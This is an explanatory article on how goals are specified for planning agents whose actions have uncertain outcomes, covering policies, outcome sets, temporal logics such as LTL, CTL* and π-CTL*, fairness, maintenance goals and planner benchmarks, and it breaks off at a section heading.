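# Agent goals when actions have several possible outcomes: acceptable trajectories, acceptable policies and dependence on the available options

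## Actions with several outcomes, policies and trajectories

In automated planning, the branch of artificial intelligence that works out in advance what an agent should do, a goal is a condition that determines which courses of action the agent may take. The simplest goals name a state of the world for the agent to reach, such as a robot being in a certain room. Researchers later extended goals to cover the whole path, because a user may also care how the robot gets there (without hitting a wall, say) or may want the robot to keep something true indefinitely, in which case there is no final state. When actions have unpredictable results, one plan can unfold in many different ways, so a goal must specify which sets of possible histories are acceptable.

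Baral and Zhao (2006), in *Goal Specification, Non-determinism and Quantifying over Policies*, argued that whether a plan satisfies a goal like "try your best to reach the room" depends on the surroundings in which the agent has to carry it out. On the rival view, the goal stays fixed and only the agent's choice varies with its options. Both positions use the same small set of formal terms.

### States, actions and transitions

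A *domain* consists of states, actions and a transition function. A *state* is a complete description of the situation at one moment. In planning, states are built from *fluents*, which are properties whose values can change over time. Suppose a robot in a corridor has to get into a room. Three fluents are enough to describe the situation: whether the door is open, whether the door is jammed, and whether the robot is inside. The robot is in the corridor in three of the four states that matter. In *closed* the door is shut but working, in *open* it is open, and in *jammed* it cannot be moved. In the fourth state, *inside*, the robot is in the room.

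The *transition function* Φ gives, for each state s and action a, the set Φ(s,a) of states that may come next. *Representing and Reasoning about Goals and Policies of Agents* (Zhao, 2010) calls an action *executable* in s if Φ(s,a) has at least one member, *deterministic* if it has exactly one, and *non-deterministic* if it has more than one. Φ does not give the probabilities of these states. For the robot, Φ looks like this.

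| State | Action | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| closed | push the door | open, closed |
| closed | kick the door | open, jammed |
| closed or open | ring for the caretaker | open |
| open | enter | inside |
| any state | nop | the same state |

Pushing and kicking are non-deterministic. Ringing is deterministic, since this caretaker always comes and leaves the door open. Entering is not executable in *closed*, so Φ(closed, enter) is the empty set. The last row is the "do nothing" action *nop*, which Baral and Zhao include in every state of every domain, with Φ(s, nop) = {s}. The agent therefore always has an executable action, and can stay where it is once it has finished its task.

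A *trajectory* is an infinite sequence of states in which each state after the first belongs to Φ(s,a), where s is the state just before it and a is some action. One trajectory for the robot is closed, closed, open, inside, inside, and so on for ever.

### Policies and their outcome sets

In a deterministic domain, a plan can be a list of actions, because the agent can compute in advance the state after each one. In the door example, no list is guaranteed to work, because a push may fail. If the robot follows "push, enter" and the push fails, it cannot enter through the closed door. If it follows "push, push, enter" and the first push works, it cannot carry out the second, because the domain has no push in *open*. Even if pushing an open door were harmless, any finite number of pushes might all fail.

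Fixed lists of actions sometimes succeed despite the uncertainty, and *Conformant Planning via Symbolic Model Checking* (Cimatti and Roveri, 2000) presents a method for finding them. One example is "Push, ring, enter", which works only because the door is open after the ring, whether it was open or shut after the push. If the caretaker goes home, no list of actions is certain to get the robot into the room.

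The robot needs a rule that takes account of how things have turned out so far. Such a rule is called a *policy*. The simpler kind, a *memoryless* policy, gives one action for each state, whatever came before. "In *closed*, push; in *open*, enter; otherwise, nop" is memoryless, and it works after any number of failed pushes. A *history-dependent* policy gives an action for each finite sequence of states that the agent may have passed through. "Push up to three times, then ring" is history-dependent, because the robot has to push the first time it is in *closed* and ring the fourth time.

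Memoryless policies, which consider only the latest state, are a special case of history-dependent policies. History-dependent policies can also achieve goals that no memoryless policy can. Zhao gives an example with four states. The agent starts in s₁ and must visit a state where p is true, then a state where q is true. One action leads from s₁ to s₂, where p holds, and another leads from s₁ to s₄, where q holds. The only way out of s₂ is a non-deterministic action that returns to s₁ either directly or through s₃. The agent therefore has to act differently the second time it is in s₁, which a memoryless policy cannot do. A fixed list of actions fails too, because the agent does not know in advance which way back it will take.

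The *outcome set* of a policy is the set of trajectories that can result when an agent follows the policy from a given state. For a memoryless policy π, a trajectory s₀, s₁, s₂, … belongs to the outcome set if each sᵢ₊₁ is a member of Φ(sᵢ, π(sᵢ)). For a history-dependent policy, π takes the whole sequence s₀, …, sᵢ as input instead of sᵢ alone. The policy "push up to three times, then ring" has four trajectories in its outcome set: the door opens on the first, second or third push, or the caretaker opens it. The policy "push until the door opens" has infinitely many, because for every positive integer n there is a trajectory on which the nth push works, and there is also one on which the door never opens.

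### Temporal operators and path quantifiers

To state conditions on trajectories precisely, planners borrow from temporal logic, which computer scientists first used to describe the behaviour of programs. *Linear temporal logic* (LTL) evaluates a formula at a position on a single trajectory, and has four main operators:

- ○f ("next f") is true if f is true at the following position. ○open holds at a moment when the door will be open one step later.
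- ◇f ("eventually f") is true if f is true now or at some later position. ◇inside holds if the robot gets into the room sooner or later.
- □f ("always f") is true if f is true now and at every later position. □¬jammed holds if the door never jams (¬ means "not").
- f U g ("f until g") is true if g is true now or later, and f is true at every position before that. ¬jammed U inside holds if the robot gets in and the door does not jam before it does.

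Operators can be combined. For example, □◇f means that at every point, f is true then or will be true later, so f is true infinitely often.

An LTL formula can describe only the trajectory on which it is evaluated. *CTL\**, a branching-time logic, adds two path quantifiers, A ("for all paths") and E ("there is a path"), which turn a condition on trajectories into a condition on a state. In the state *closed*, E◇inside is true because at least one trajectory from there leads into the room. In *jammed*, A□¬inside is true because every trajectory stays in the corridor.

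Zhao illustrates E with a robot that must travel to a place B without ever being more than two steps from a charging station on the way. If p means "there is a charging station here", the goal is (p ∨ E○p ∨ E○E○p) U at_B, where ∨ means "or". The robot must always be able to reach a charger within two steps, but those steps need not lie on the route it actually takes. LTL cannot express this condition on side branches.

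### Weak, strong and strong cyclic policies

Suppose the goal is to reach a state where p is true. *Weak, Strong, and Strong Cyclic Planning via Symbolic Model Checking* (Cimatti, Pistore and colleagues, 2003) distinguishes three standards for a policy. A *weak* policy has some chance of reaching the goal, while a *strong* policy is guaranteed to reach it. A *strong cyclic* policy works by trial and error. It may return to the same states repeatedly, but at every point before p is reached, following the policy can still lead to p.

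The robot has a policy of each kind. Kicking the door and then entering is only weak, because the kick may open the door but may also jam it, and then the robot can no longer get in. Ringing and then entering is strong. Pushing until the door opens is strong cyclic but not strong, since one trajectory in its outcome set is an endless series of failed pushes. Every strong policy is also strong cyclic, and every strong cyclic policy is also weak.

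In symbols, the weak standard is E◇p, the strong standard is A◇p, and the strong cyclic standard is A□E◇p, provided that A and E range only over trajectories that can occur under the policy. If A ranged over every trajectory in the domain, A◇inside would be false in *closed* even though ringing the bell is certain to get the robot inside, because the domain also includes trajectories on which the robot stands still forever.

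The formula for the strong cyclic standard comes from *Strong Cyclic Planning Revisited* (Daniele, Traverso and Vardi, 1999). Taken literally, it is slightly too strict, because it also restricts what the agent does after success. A robot that entered the room, came out again and jammed the door behind it would fail, although it had reached its goal. *Fully Observable Non-deterministic Planning as Assumption-Based Reactive Synthesis* (D'Ippolito, Rodríguez and Sardina, 2018) uses a correction due to Pistore and Traverso, A(E◇p W p), which requires p to remain reachable only until the agent reaches it. W is a weaker "until" that does not require its second part ever to come true.

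An agent may have to settle for less than a strong policy because often none exists. Helmert and Nebel point out in their lecture slides *AI Planning* that a strong plan can reach its goal without visiting any state twice, which puts a fixed limit on how long it can take. Some ordinary tasks have no such limit. Hitting a coconut may fail to break it and leave everything as it was. Building a house of cards is worse, since a failure can undo earlier progress. In both cases the agent must be ready to return to a state it has already been in, and it can't know beforehand how many attempts it will need.

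### Fairness

A strong cyclic policy allows a trajectory on which every attempt fails. Planners therefore assume that the environment satisfies *fairness*, which means roughly that an action the agent retries forever does not fail forever. This assumption excludes the trajectory of endless failed pushes, and the robot gets in on every remaining trajectory.

The rough version is too weak, as D'Ippolito and colleagues show with two coins. An agent picks up both coins, flips the first, flips the second, and starts again unless both show heads. Suppose the results alternate for ever between heads then tails, and tails then heads. Each coin lands both ways infinitely often, so no action fails for ever, but two heads never come up together. The rough version allows this because it treats "flip the second coin" as the same action whatever the first coin shows. D'Ippolito and colleagues therefore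 state the condition separately for each state, requiring that if the agent takes action a in state s infinitely often, each member of Φ(s,a) follows infinitely often. The alternating run violates this condition because the second coin lands tails whenever the first shows heads.

They prove that, with fairness in this form, a memoryless policy is strong cyclic exactly when it reaches the goal on every fair trajectory. For one direction, suppose a fair trajectory of a strong cyclic policy never reaches p. There are finitely many states, so the trajectory visits some state infinitely often, and the policy allows a finite route from that state to p. By fairness, the trajectory takes the first step of the route infinitely often, so it visits the second state of the route infinitely often. The same reasoning applies to each later state, so the trajectory reaches p, which contradicts the supposition.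 For the other direction, a policy that is not strong cyclic can lead, before p has been true, to a state from which the policy cannot reach p. Any fair continuation from there gives a fair trajectory that misses the goal.

Another way to make the idea precise is to assume that each possible outcome has some unknown probability above zero, and to require that the policy reach p with probability one. If each push had a one in ten chance of opening the door, the chance of fifty failures in a row would be about half of one per cent, and the chance of failing forever would be zero. The chance of failing forever would be zero for any fixed chance of success above zero, so the method suits domains that don't specify probabilities.

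Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin (2019), in *Stochastic Fairness and Language-Theoretic Fairness in Planning on Nondeterministic Domains*, confirm that the two versions of fairness agree whenever the goal is to reach some state, but can differ for goals about the shape of the path. In one of their examples, a token moves between left, middle and right positions, and from the middle it may go either way. The trajectory left, middle, right, middle, repeated forever, is fair in the first sense, since the token leaves the middle in both directions infinitely often. Yet it never satisfies the goal "at some point, go from left to middle and straight back to left", which a token moving at random would satisfy with probability one. Aminof and colleagues found that several published planning algorithms were based on a confusion between the two notions.

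Either way, fairness is an assumption about the world and may be false. If someone is holding the door shut from the other side, the agent could push forever without opening it, so it needs a strong policy.

### What kind of object is a goal?

*Initial States and Goals*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, mentions common kinds of goal for deterministic domains, which require a condition to be true in the final state, in every state along the way, or somewhere in the plan. One trajectory is enough to check whether such a condition is met.

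When actions have several possible outcomes, a single policy can produce several trajectories. If the instruction is "get into the room" and the robot pushes until the door opens, it gets in on every trajectory but one, and it is unclear from the instruction whether that is good enough. "Try your best to get into the room" is harder to interpret. Kicking the door seems a poor effort while the caretaker is on duty, but it may well be the robot's best effort on a night when nobody answers the bell and the door is too stiff to push. The kicking policy has the same outcome set on both occasions. These examples raise the question of whether a goal is a set of trajectories, a set of outcome sets, or, as Zhao proposes, a mapping that takes the initial state and the transition function into account. They also raise the question of whether judging if a policy meets a goal requires knowing what else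 the agent could have done, as well as what the policy can lead to.

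## The view that a goal is a fixed set of acceptable trajectories

The simplest view is that a goal is a set T of trajectories. A trajectory is acceptable exactly when it is in T, whatever else the agent could have done. Such a goal is *absolute*, meaning that whether a trajectory is acceptable does not depend on the domain. Planning researchers came to this view gradually, as they met goals that they could not express as conditions on a final state.

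### From final states to whole paths

In classical planning, where the agent knows its initial state and every action is deterministic, a goal is a condition on the last state of the plan. Zhao notes that this leaves out restrictions on the route, such as not hitting a wall, and maintenance goals that have no final state. *Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics* (2012) gives the example of a Mars robot that must always keep its fuel above a certain level.

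A condition on the whole trajectory can express both, and it still covers final-state goals. In *Complexity and approximation studies of finding polynomially bounded length plans*, Baral, Kreinovich and colleagues (2003) treat a finite plan as an infinite trajectory whose last state repeats forever. They write goals in LTL, as Bacchus and Kabanza had proposed in the 1990s. Each LTL formula stands for the set of trajectories on which it is true.

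| Goal | Formula |
|---|---|
| End up in the room | ◇□inside |
| Keep the fuel above the threshold | □fuel_ok |
| Get to the room without hitting the wall | ◇□inside ∧ □¬hit_wall |

The first formula, ◇□inside, requires the robot to end up in the room and stay there. Without the □, it would also be true if the robot went in and straight out again. The formula "inside" alone would be of little use, because LTL evaluates a goal at the initial state. As Baral, Kreinovich and colleagues point out, the empty plan satisfies this formula if the robot starts in the room, and no plan satisfies it otherwise.

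LTL can also distinguish restrictions that sound alike in English. Suppose a robot must reach its destination and obey one of three rules about doors. The first, □(closed → ○closed), forbids it from opening a closed door. The second, □((closed ∧ ○¬closed) → ○○closed), lets it open a door only if the door is closed again at the next step. The third, □((closed ∧ ○¬closed) → ◇□closed), lets it open a door as long as the door is eventually closed for good. A robot that opens a door, leaves it open for two steps and then shuts it for good breaks the first two rules but obeys the third.

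Goals can also differ in how long a restriction lasts. Baral, Kreinovich and colleagues give an automatic spy plane the goal ◇□reached ∧ □¬detected, so a detection after arrival still counts as a failure. A robot with the goal "clear U reached" has to keep the way ahead clear only until it arrives.

The distinction between maintaining a condition and reaching one is still in use. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) divides an agent's goals into invariant goals, which are constraints the agent must maintain continuously, and transient goals, which drive its day-to-day activity.

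### Maintenance goals that tolerate interference

The formula □f is too strict for many maintenance goals, because outside events can make f false before the agent can act. The weaker □◇f allows f to fail as long as it always comes true again. Baral, Eiter and colleagues (2008), in *Maintenance Goals of Agents in a Dynamic Environment*, argue that this is often still too strict. In one of their examples, an agent has to keep a customer service inbox empty. If messages arrive faster than the agent can process them, the inbox may never be empty again, and □◇empty is false even though the agent does all it can. Likewise, they would not blame a cleaner for the state of a room that is always in use.

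Their alternative is *k-maintainability*, which Nakamura, Baral and Bjäreland first proposed in *Maintainability* (2000). Roughly, the agent must restore f within k steps once outside actions stop. The definition separates the agent's actions from outside actions and considers the set of all states that can arise when the agent follows its policy and any possible outside action may occur. The policy k-maintains f if, from each of these states, f comes true within k steps provided that no outside action occurs during them. If one does occur, the agent lands in another state in the set, and the same guarantee holds from there.

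*Reasoning about Agent Programs* calls a maintenance goal *reactive* if the agent has to restore a condition after a violation, and *proactive* if the agent has to prevent the violation.

Baral, Eiter and colleagues illustrate k-maintainability with two buffers, each with room for three objects. Outside events add objects to the first buffer. The agent can move an object from one buffer to the other, and it can process an object in the second, which removes it. Its goal is to keep the first buffer empty. No policy can ensure that the first buffer becomes empty again and again, because new objects may always arrive in time to prevent it. Suppose the first buffer holds one object and the second holds two. A new object arrives, the agent moves one across, and it then has to process one because the second buffer is full. The buffers now hold one and two objects again, and the cycle can repeat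 forever.

But if nothing interferes, the agent needs at most six steps. In the worst case both buffers are full, so the agent processes three objects and then moves three across. The goal is therefore 6-maintainable. Emptying both buffers takes at most nine steps.

Nakamura and colleagues note that if each step takes at most t units of time, a designer can limit outside requests to one every k × t units, which gives the system time to recover between requests. They also argued that any system that is *stabilizable*, meaning that some policy makes f true infinitely often whatever happens outside, is also maintainable. The 2008 article describes an exception. If every route to f includes an outside action, such as a delivery the agent has to wait for, f may come true infinitely often even though the agent could never bring it about alone.

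An LTL formula about f alone cannot express k-maintainability, because a sequence of states does not show who caused each change. Baral, Eiter and colleagues therefore add a fluent, *interfered*, which is true in any state that an outside action has just produced. If g stands for "interfered ∨ f", the goal is

□(g ∨ ○g ∨ ○○g ∨ …),

where the last term has k copies of ○. In other words, at every moment, either f is true or an outside action interferes within k steps. With this extra information in the states, k-maintainability is a set of trajectories like any other LTL goal.

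A trajectory on which messages keep arriving forever satisfies this formula whether the agent works hard or does nothing. The idle agent still fails to maintain the inbox, because its policy also allows a trajectory on which one message arrives, nothing else happens, and the message stays in the inbox forever. To tell the two agents apart, one has to look at all the trajectories their policies allow.

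### The subset rule

Write Out(π, s) for the outcome set of policy π from state s. The policy meets the goal T from s if

Out(π, s) ⊆ T.

Every trajectory that can occur must be acceptable. Zhao uses this rule for LTL goals, but first removes from T the trajectories that the domain does not allow from s. This does not change which policies satisfy the rule, since Out(π, s) contains only trajectories that the domain allows. The initial state and the transition function help determine which trajectories a policy can produce, but not whether a given trajectory is acceptable.

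Take the robot in the corridor, starting in *closed*, with the goal ◇□inside ∧ □¬jammed. It has to get into the room and stay there, and the door must never jam. Under the policy "push up to three times, then ring, and enter as soon as the door is open", there are four possible trajectories:

- closed, open, inside, inside, …
- closed, closed, open, inside, inside, …
- closed, closed, closed, open, inside, inside, …
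- closed, closed, closed, closed, open, inside, inside, …

On each of these trajectories, the robot ends up in the room and stays there, and the door never jams. The whole outcome set lies inside T, so the policy meets the goal.

A policy fails if any trajectory it can produce is unacceptable. "Push until the door opens, then enter" fails because ◇□inside is false on the trajectory where every push fails, forever. "Kick the door, then enter if it opens" fails because it can produce the trajectory closed, jammed, jammed, …. The rule treats the two policies alike, although the first goes wrong only if every push fails and the second can go wrong at the first kick.

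Because the rule applies to each trajectory separately, adding possible outcomes to a failing policy cannot make it succeed. If the kicking policy fails because the door might jam, it still fails even if the door might also open.

### The case for fixed goals

An absolute goal is attractive mainly because a user can state it without knowing what the agent can do. The formula ◇□inside ∧ □¬jammed means the same thing whether or not the robot has a key or the building has a caretaker. New actions change Φ and may change which policies pass, but they don't change T.

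Given a full record of the states that the robot went through, an observer can also check whether the run was acceptable without a model of the domain or a list of what else the robot might have done. A finite record can prove that the robot violated some goals but not others. A record of the robot hitting the wall proves that it violated □¬hit_wall, but no finite record can prove that it violated ◇inside, because the robot may still get in later.

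Someone who holds this view must still account for policies that cannot guarantee success. One way is to separate the goal from the *standard of solution*, which sets how reliably a policy must produce trajectories in T. The strong standard is the subset rule, and the strong cyclic and weak standards are less strict.

*The Planning Spectrum* (Pistore and Vardi, 2011) extends this idea to every LTL formula. It describes two players who take turns choosing the outcomes of the agent's actions. Player A tries to make the formula false and player E tries to make it true. Each turn lasts a finite number of steps, except the last, which covers the rest of the trajectory. A string of letters gives the order of play, so A alone is the strong standard and E alone is the weak one. Under AE, player A chooses the outcomes for some finite time and E chooses the rest. If the goal is to reach a certain state,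 AE is the strong cyclic standard, because E can always win only if the goal state can still be reached whatever outcomes A has chosen.

There are infinitely many such strings, but Pistore and Vardi prove that only eight give distinct standards. For the goal of reaching a state, only the three familiar standards remain.

In the main example, an agent builds a tower from three blocks. The tower may collapse when the agent adds a block, or when something bumps the table while the agent waits. Suppose the agent must build the tower and then take it down. A plan that stops after a collapse meets the standard E but not AE, while a plan that keeps rebuilding meets AE. If the tower must eventually stand forever (◇□tower), a plan can meet AE but not AEA, because A then has the last turn and can bump the table. If the tower only has to be standing infinitely often (□◇tower), a plan can succeed even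 when the two players alternate forever, because E can have the tower rebuilt on each of its turns.

This flexibility does not make planning harder in the worst case. Pistore and Vardi's planning algorithm takes time doubly exponential in the size of the formula, and planning under the strong standard alone is already that hard.

If the domain supplies probabilities, a planner can use another standard. *General agents contain world models* (2025) defines an optimal agent as one whose policy maximises the probability of achieving each goal it is given. It defines agents with limited ability separately, but the goals are the same for both kinds of agent.

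The other way to deal with a shortfall is to assume something about the environment, such as fairness. The test then becomes Out(π, s) ∩ Fair ⊆ T, where Fair is the set of fair trajectories, and the policy "push until the door opens, then enter" passes it. Adding every unfair trajectory to T would give the same results, but Φ determines which trajectories are unfair, so T would have to change from one domain to the next, and it is better to keep the assumption separate.

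### When no policy guarantees the goal

Suppose the caretaker has gone home and the door is too stiff to push open. The robot can kick the door, which might get it into the room, or stand still, which will not. Neither action guarantees success, so neither satisfies the subset rule, and the goal gives the robot no reason to prefer the kick.

Switching to a weaker standard works in any one domain, but no single standard gives sensible results in all of them. The table below shows which policies each standard accepts for the goal ◇□inside, if the robot always enters once the door is open.

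| Standard | Caretaker on duty | No caretaker | No caretaker and a stiff door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | ring | none | none |
| Strong cyclic | ring, push | push | none |
| Weak | ring, push, kick | push, kick | kick |

The strong standard rejects everything the robot could do in two of the three domains. The weak standard always accepts something, but while the caretaker is on duty it allows the robot to kick the door, which might jam, even though the robot could ring the bell. To get good behaviour in all three domains, a designer would have to use the strong standard in the first, the strong cyclic standard in the second and the weak standard in the third.

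Somebody therefore has to choose the standard separately for each domain, and to choose well they need to know which policies are available, which the person who stated the goal may not know. A defender of fixed goals can answer that a goal only has to define success, and that how much risk of failure to accept is a separate question. This is reasonable, but it weakens the claim that a user can carry the same goal to any domain, because the standard needed to apply the formula may have to change even if the formula stays the same.

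It is also debatable whether the standard is separate from the goal. Pistore and Vardi include the string of letters in the goal, so reaching the room under A and reaching it under AE are different goals. For them, a goal is a set of execution trees, each containing all the trajectories that a single plan can produce.

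## The view that a goal judges all the outcomes of a policy together

If a plan's possible histories form one object, a goal can accept or reject that object as a whole. On this view a goal is a collection G of outcome sets, and a policy π meets it from state s if

Out(π, s) ∈ G.

The execution trees of Pistore and Vardi contain almost the same information as outcome sets. Trajectories in a tree share a path until they first differ, and the tree also records the agent's action at each point.

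### Why no set of trajectories is enough

Suppose the caretaker has gone home, and the user asks the robot for a strong cyclic policy: until the robot is inside, it must always still be possible for it to get in. Pushing until the door opens and then entering meets this requirement. Standing still does not. Yet under the subset rule, every set T of trajectories that accepts the pushing policy also accepts standing still:

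1. Every push may fail, so the outcome set of the pushing policy includes the trajectory closed, closed, closed, …. If T accepts the policy, T contains this trajectory.
2. The outcome set of standing still contains this trajectory and no other.
3. T therefore accepts standing still.

Pushing is better than standing still because it makes other trajectories possible, on which the door opens. Those trajectories don't count in a policy's favor under the subset rule, which compares policies only by their unacceptable trajectories. Every unacceptable trajectory that is possible when standing still is also possible when pushing.

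T can work in a single domain if trajectories record actions as well as states. Pushing forever and doing nothing forever are then different trajectories, so T can contain one without the other. When the door is unreliable, T has to contain the endless run of pushes for the pushing policy to be acceptable. But in a building where the door is too stiff to open, that run is the policy's only trajectory, so the same T accepts a policy that has no chance of success. A user who wants to use one T in both buildings will therefore get the wrong answer in one of them.

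Collections of outcome sets can express any goal that the subset rule can. For any T, if G contains exactly the outcome sets that lie inside T, the two tests give the same result. Most collections do not correspond to any T. With three trajectories, there are 8 possible sets T but 128 possible collections, because there are 7 non-empty outcome sets to include or leave out.

The strong cyclic standard is one such collection. Another comes from a courier robot that may leave parcels at the front desk or in the mail room, as long as the recipient can know in advance which it will be. A policy that always uses the front desk is acceptable, and so is one that always uses the mail room, but one that might use either is not. Any T that accepts the two reliable policies contains all their trajectories, so it also accepts the unreliable one.

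Computer security also needs conditions on sets of runs. Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider introduced the term *hyperproperty* for a set of sets of traces, where a trace is a record of one run of a system. A standard example is noninterference, which requires that secret inputs make no difference to what an outsider can observe. Showing a violation takes two runs that have the same public inputs but look different from outside. A collection G of outcome sets is a hyperproperty, with the policy as the system. A hospital robot would have a goal of this kind if it had to hide from people in the corridor which of two patients it was visiting.

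When a goal judges outcomes together, the full record of a run is no longer enough to judge that run. If the record lists only states, a door that stays closed fits both the robot that keeps pushing and the robot that stands still. To apply G, the observer also has to know the policy, and know the domain well enough to work out what else could have happened.

### CTL\* and paths outside the policy

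CTL\* is a natural candidate for expressing such goals because its quantifiers range over many paths. In the usual semantics, however, A and E cover every path in the domain, including those that the agent's policy rules out. As a result, neither A◇inside nor E◇inside can distinguish a good policy from a bad one. A◇inside is false in *closed* even under the strong policy of ringing and entering. E◇inside is true there even if the robot's policy is to stand still, since the domain contains a path into the room.

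Zhao applies the subset rule to CTL\* goals as well as LTL goals. A CTL\* goal is therefore still a set of trajectories in any given domain, so it cannot express the strong cyclic standard, as the argument about the pushing robot shows.

Zhao's own proof compares two domains with the same three states. In both, the agent starts in s₁ and can move to s₂ or s₃. We can call them the *choice* domain and the *chance* domain. The choice domain has two actions, one leading to s₂ and the other to s₃. The chance domain has a single action, which may lead to either state.

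Every CTL\* formula has the same truth value in both domains, at s₁ and on every trajectory from it. Zhao proves this by induction on the depth of the formula. An atomic formula depends only on the state, and the states are the same. "And", "or", "not" and the temporal operators combine truth values that are already the same in both domains. A and E range over the same paths in both domains, because a path is a sequence of states and does not include the actions.

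A user who prefers s₂ but will accept s₃ when the agent cannot choose might want a goal that accepts only the trajectory s₁, s₂, s₂, … in the choice domain, but accepts both this trajectory and s₁, s₃, s₃, … in the chance domain. No CTL\* formula can express this goal, because the formula would have to be false on s₁, s₃, s₃, … in the choice domain and true on the same trajectory in the chance domain.

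The proof starts from a goal that varies with the domain, so it will not persuade anyone who thinks that goals never do. The induction also shows that CTL\* cannot state that the agent is able to guarantee p, and this is harder to dismiss. If p is true only in s₂, the agent can guarantee p in the choice domain but not in the chance domain, yet every CTL\* formula has the same truth value at s₁ in both domains.

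Pereira found the same weakness in CTL, a more restricted relative of CTL\*. The semantics of CTL does not distinguish between the actions that produce the transitions. Pereira's alternative, α-CTL, builds the choice of action into the operators. Its formula for "p at every next state" is true if some action leads to p whatever the outcome. This formula is true at s₁ in the choice domain and false at s₁ in the chance domain.

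A planner can also keep CTL\* and change the structure on which it evaluates the formula. Pistore and Vardi evaluate CTL\* formulas on a plan's execution tree, which contains only the plan's own paths. A□E◇p then expresses the strong cyclic standard, with the small correction for what happens after success. So only the range of the path quantifiers needs to change.

### π-CTL\*

In 2004, Baral and Zhao's *Goal specification in presence of non-deterministic actions* kept the usual meanings of A and E and added two quantifiers for the policy's own paths. A_pol means "for all paths that can occur under the policy", and E_pol means "there is a path that can occur under the policy". The resulting logic is called π-CTL\*. Restricting A and E to the policy would not have been enough, because some goals need both kinds of quantifier. One such goal is to guarantee reaching a state from which p can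 never come about, whatever anyone does later. Its formula is A_pol◇□¬E◇p, where A_pol covers what the policy may lead to and E covers everything that could happen in the domain.

The truth of a π-CTL\* formula depends on a state, the transition function Φ and a policy π. The path quantifiers A and E cover paths that may go from a state s to any member of Φ(s,a), for any action a, while A_pol and E_pol cover only paths that go from s to members of Φ(s,π(s)). The other clauses are the same as in CTL\*. A policy meets a goal if the goal's formula is true in the initial state under that policy.

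A goal must therefore be a formula that is true or false in a state. An LTL formula such as ◇p becomes a goal only when a quantifier specifies which paths must satisfy it.

| Goal | Formula |
|---|---|
| Weak: p is possible at the start | E_pol◇p |
| Strong: p is certain | A_pol◇p |
| Strong cyclic: p always remains possible | A_pol□E_pol◇p |
| Maintain p for certain | A_pol□p |
| Possibly maintain p | E_pol□p |
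| Deliver to one predictable place | A_pol◇□desk ∨ A_pol◇□mail_room |

The strong cyclic formula gives the right result for both of the robot's policies. Under the pushing policy, there is a path into the room from every state the robot can be in before it enters, so E_pol◇inside is true throughout. Under the policy of standing still, the only path from *closed* stays there, so E_pol◇inside is false from the beginning.

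Maintaining p can be restated in terms of reaching ¬p, because p holds throughout exactly when ¬p is never reached. A_pol□p is therefore equivalent to ¬E_pol◇¬p, and other goals convert in the same way. For example, if a policy fails the strong cyclic standard for ¬p, then E_pol◇A_pol□p is true, which means the policy may lead to a point from which p is certain to hold for good.

These formulas also apply to policies that depend on the history, a version Zhao calls π_σ-CTL\*. The strong goal then accepts "push up to three times, then ring" as well as "ring", because both are certain to get the robot inside.

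### Goals about the whole history

The pattern A_pol□E_pol f works well when f only requires the agent to reach some state. It can go wrong with longer tasks, because the inner quantifier evaluates f afresh from the agent's current position. In Pistore and Vardi's example, the task is to build a tower of blocks and then take it down. Once the tower is standing, the agent only has to take it down, but the pattern requires that the agent still be able to build a tower and take it down from that point on. Even after the task is complete, the pattern requires that the agent be able to do the whole task again.

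Pistore and Vardi avoid this by attaching an extra label, w, to some of the points in the execution tree. For an LTL goal f under their standard AE, the formula is

A□E○□w ∧ A(◇□w → f),

where A and E range over the plan's own paths. The left-hand part requires that from every point there is a continuation labelled w all the way along. The right-hand part requires f to be true, judged from the start, on every path that is labelled w from some point on. A plan meets the standard if at least one way of placing the labels makes the formula true. Other researchers had shown that ordinary CTL\* can express these goals without labels, but the only known bound on the cost of their translation grows faster than any fixed tower of exponentials.

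Neither CTL\* nor π-CTL\* can require that two visits by the hospital robot look the same at every step. Such a goal compares paths with one another, but in both logics a new quantifier moves the evaluation to a new path, and the formula can no longer refer to the old one.

### Checking policies and finding them

Zhao proves that checking whether a policy meets a π-CTL\* goal is PSPACE-complete, as it is for CTL\*. The procedure uses two graphs, one with all the transitions in the domain and one with only those the policy allows. It labels each state with the parts of the formula that are true there, starting with the smallest parts. It uses the policy's graph to evaluate A_pol and E_pol, and the full graph to evaluate A and E.

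Finding a policy is harder, because deciding whether a suitable one exists is EXPTIME-hard when the domain is described compactly in terms of fluents. Zhao shows this with a two-player game in which each player has a set of true-or-false variables. The players take turns to flip one of their own variables or pass, and a player wins by making a certain formula true. Zhao turns the game into a planning problem by representing each of the agent's moves as a deterministic action and the opponent's whole turn as one non-deterministic action. A policy that is certain to reach the goal is then a winning strategy, so planning is at least as hard as solving the game.

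Working planners handle simpler goals of this type. *Planning as Model Checking for Extended Goals in Non-Deterministic Domains* (Pistore and Traverso, 2001) pointed out that a plan can enforce some requirements on all its executions and others on only some of them. Pistore, Bettin and Traverso (2001) reported in *Symbolic techniques for planning with extended goals in non-deterministic domains* that their planner, MBP, coped with large domains and had little overhead compared with algorithms built only to reach a goal state.

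*Planning for Temporally Extended Goals based on alpha-CTL* (dos Santos, de Barros and colleagues, 2025) describes PACTL-XR, a planner that uses α-CTL. Each goal consists of a target to reach and a condition that must hold on the way. The user also chooses whether the policy should be weak, strong or strong cyclic.

To find a strong policy, the planner works backwards from the target states. At each step it adds the states from which some action is sure to lead into the set built so far, leaving out any that break the path condition. It has found a solution once the set includes the initial state. To find a strong cyclic policy, the planner alternates between two phases. The first adds actions that may lead towards the target, and the second removes those that could lead to a dead end, from which the agent can no longer succeed. If the path condition already excludes dead ends, the planner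 can skip the second phase.

Dos Santos and colleagues looked for strong cyclic policies in four benchmark domains. They compared two established planners, PRP and PR2, with a version of their own planner that handles whole sets of states at once. A planner earned one point for each task it solved within a second. For slower solutions, the score fell with the logarithm of the time taken, reaching zero at half an hour.

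| Domain | PRP | PR2 | PACTL-XR, target only | PACTL-XR, with path condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper | 10.51 | 15 | 13.58 | 14.57 |
| Triangle Tire | 10 | 10 | 9.92 | 9.99 |
| Island | 16.69 | 30 | 27.46 | 28.97 |
| Travelling | 10 | 10 | 9.93 | 9.99 |

PRP solved two thirds of the Island tasks, and every other entry in the table represents full coverage. PR2 had the best scores overall, but neither it nor PRP accepts path conditions. Adding a condition made PACTL-XR slightly faster in all four domains. The conditions in these tests described the dead ends and so acted as hints, which helps explain the speedup. The tests did not measure how the planner performs with a restriction that a user wants for its own sake. The path condition also has to be a statement about the current state, with no temporal operators, so the planner cannot handle many π-CTL\* goals.

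### The language of Dal Lago, Pistore and Traverso

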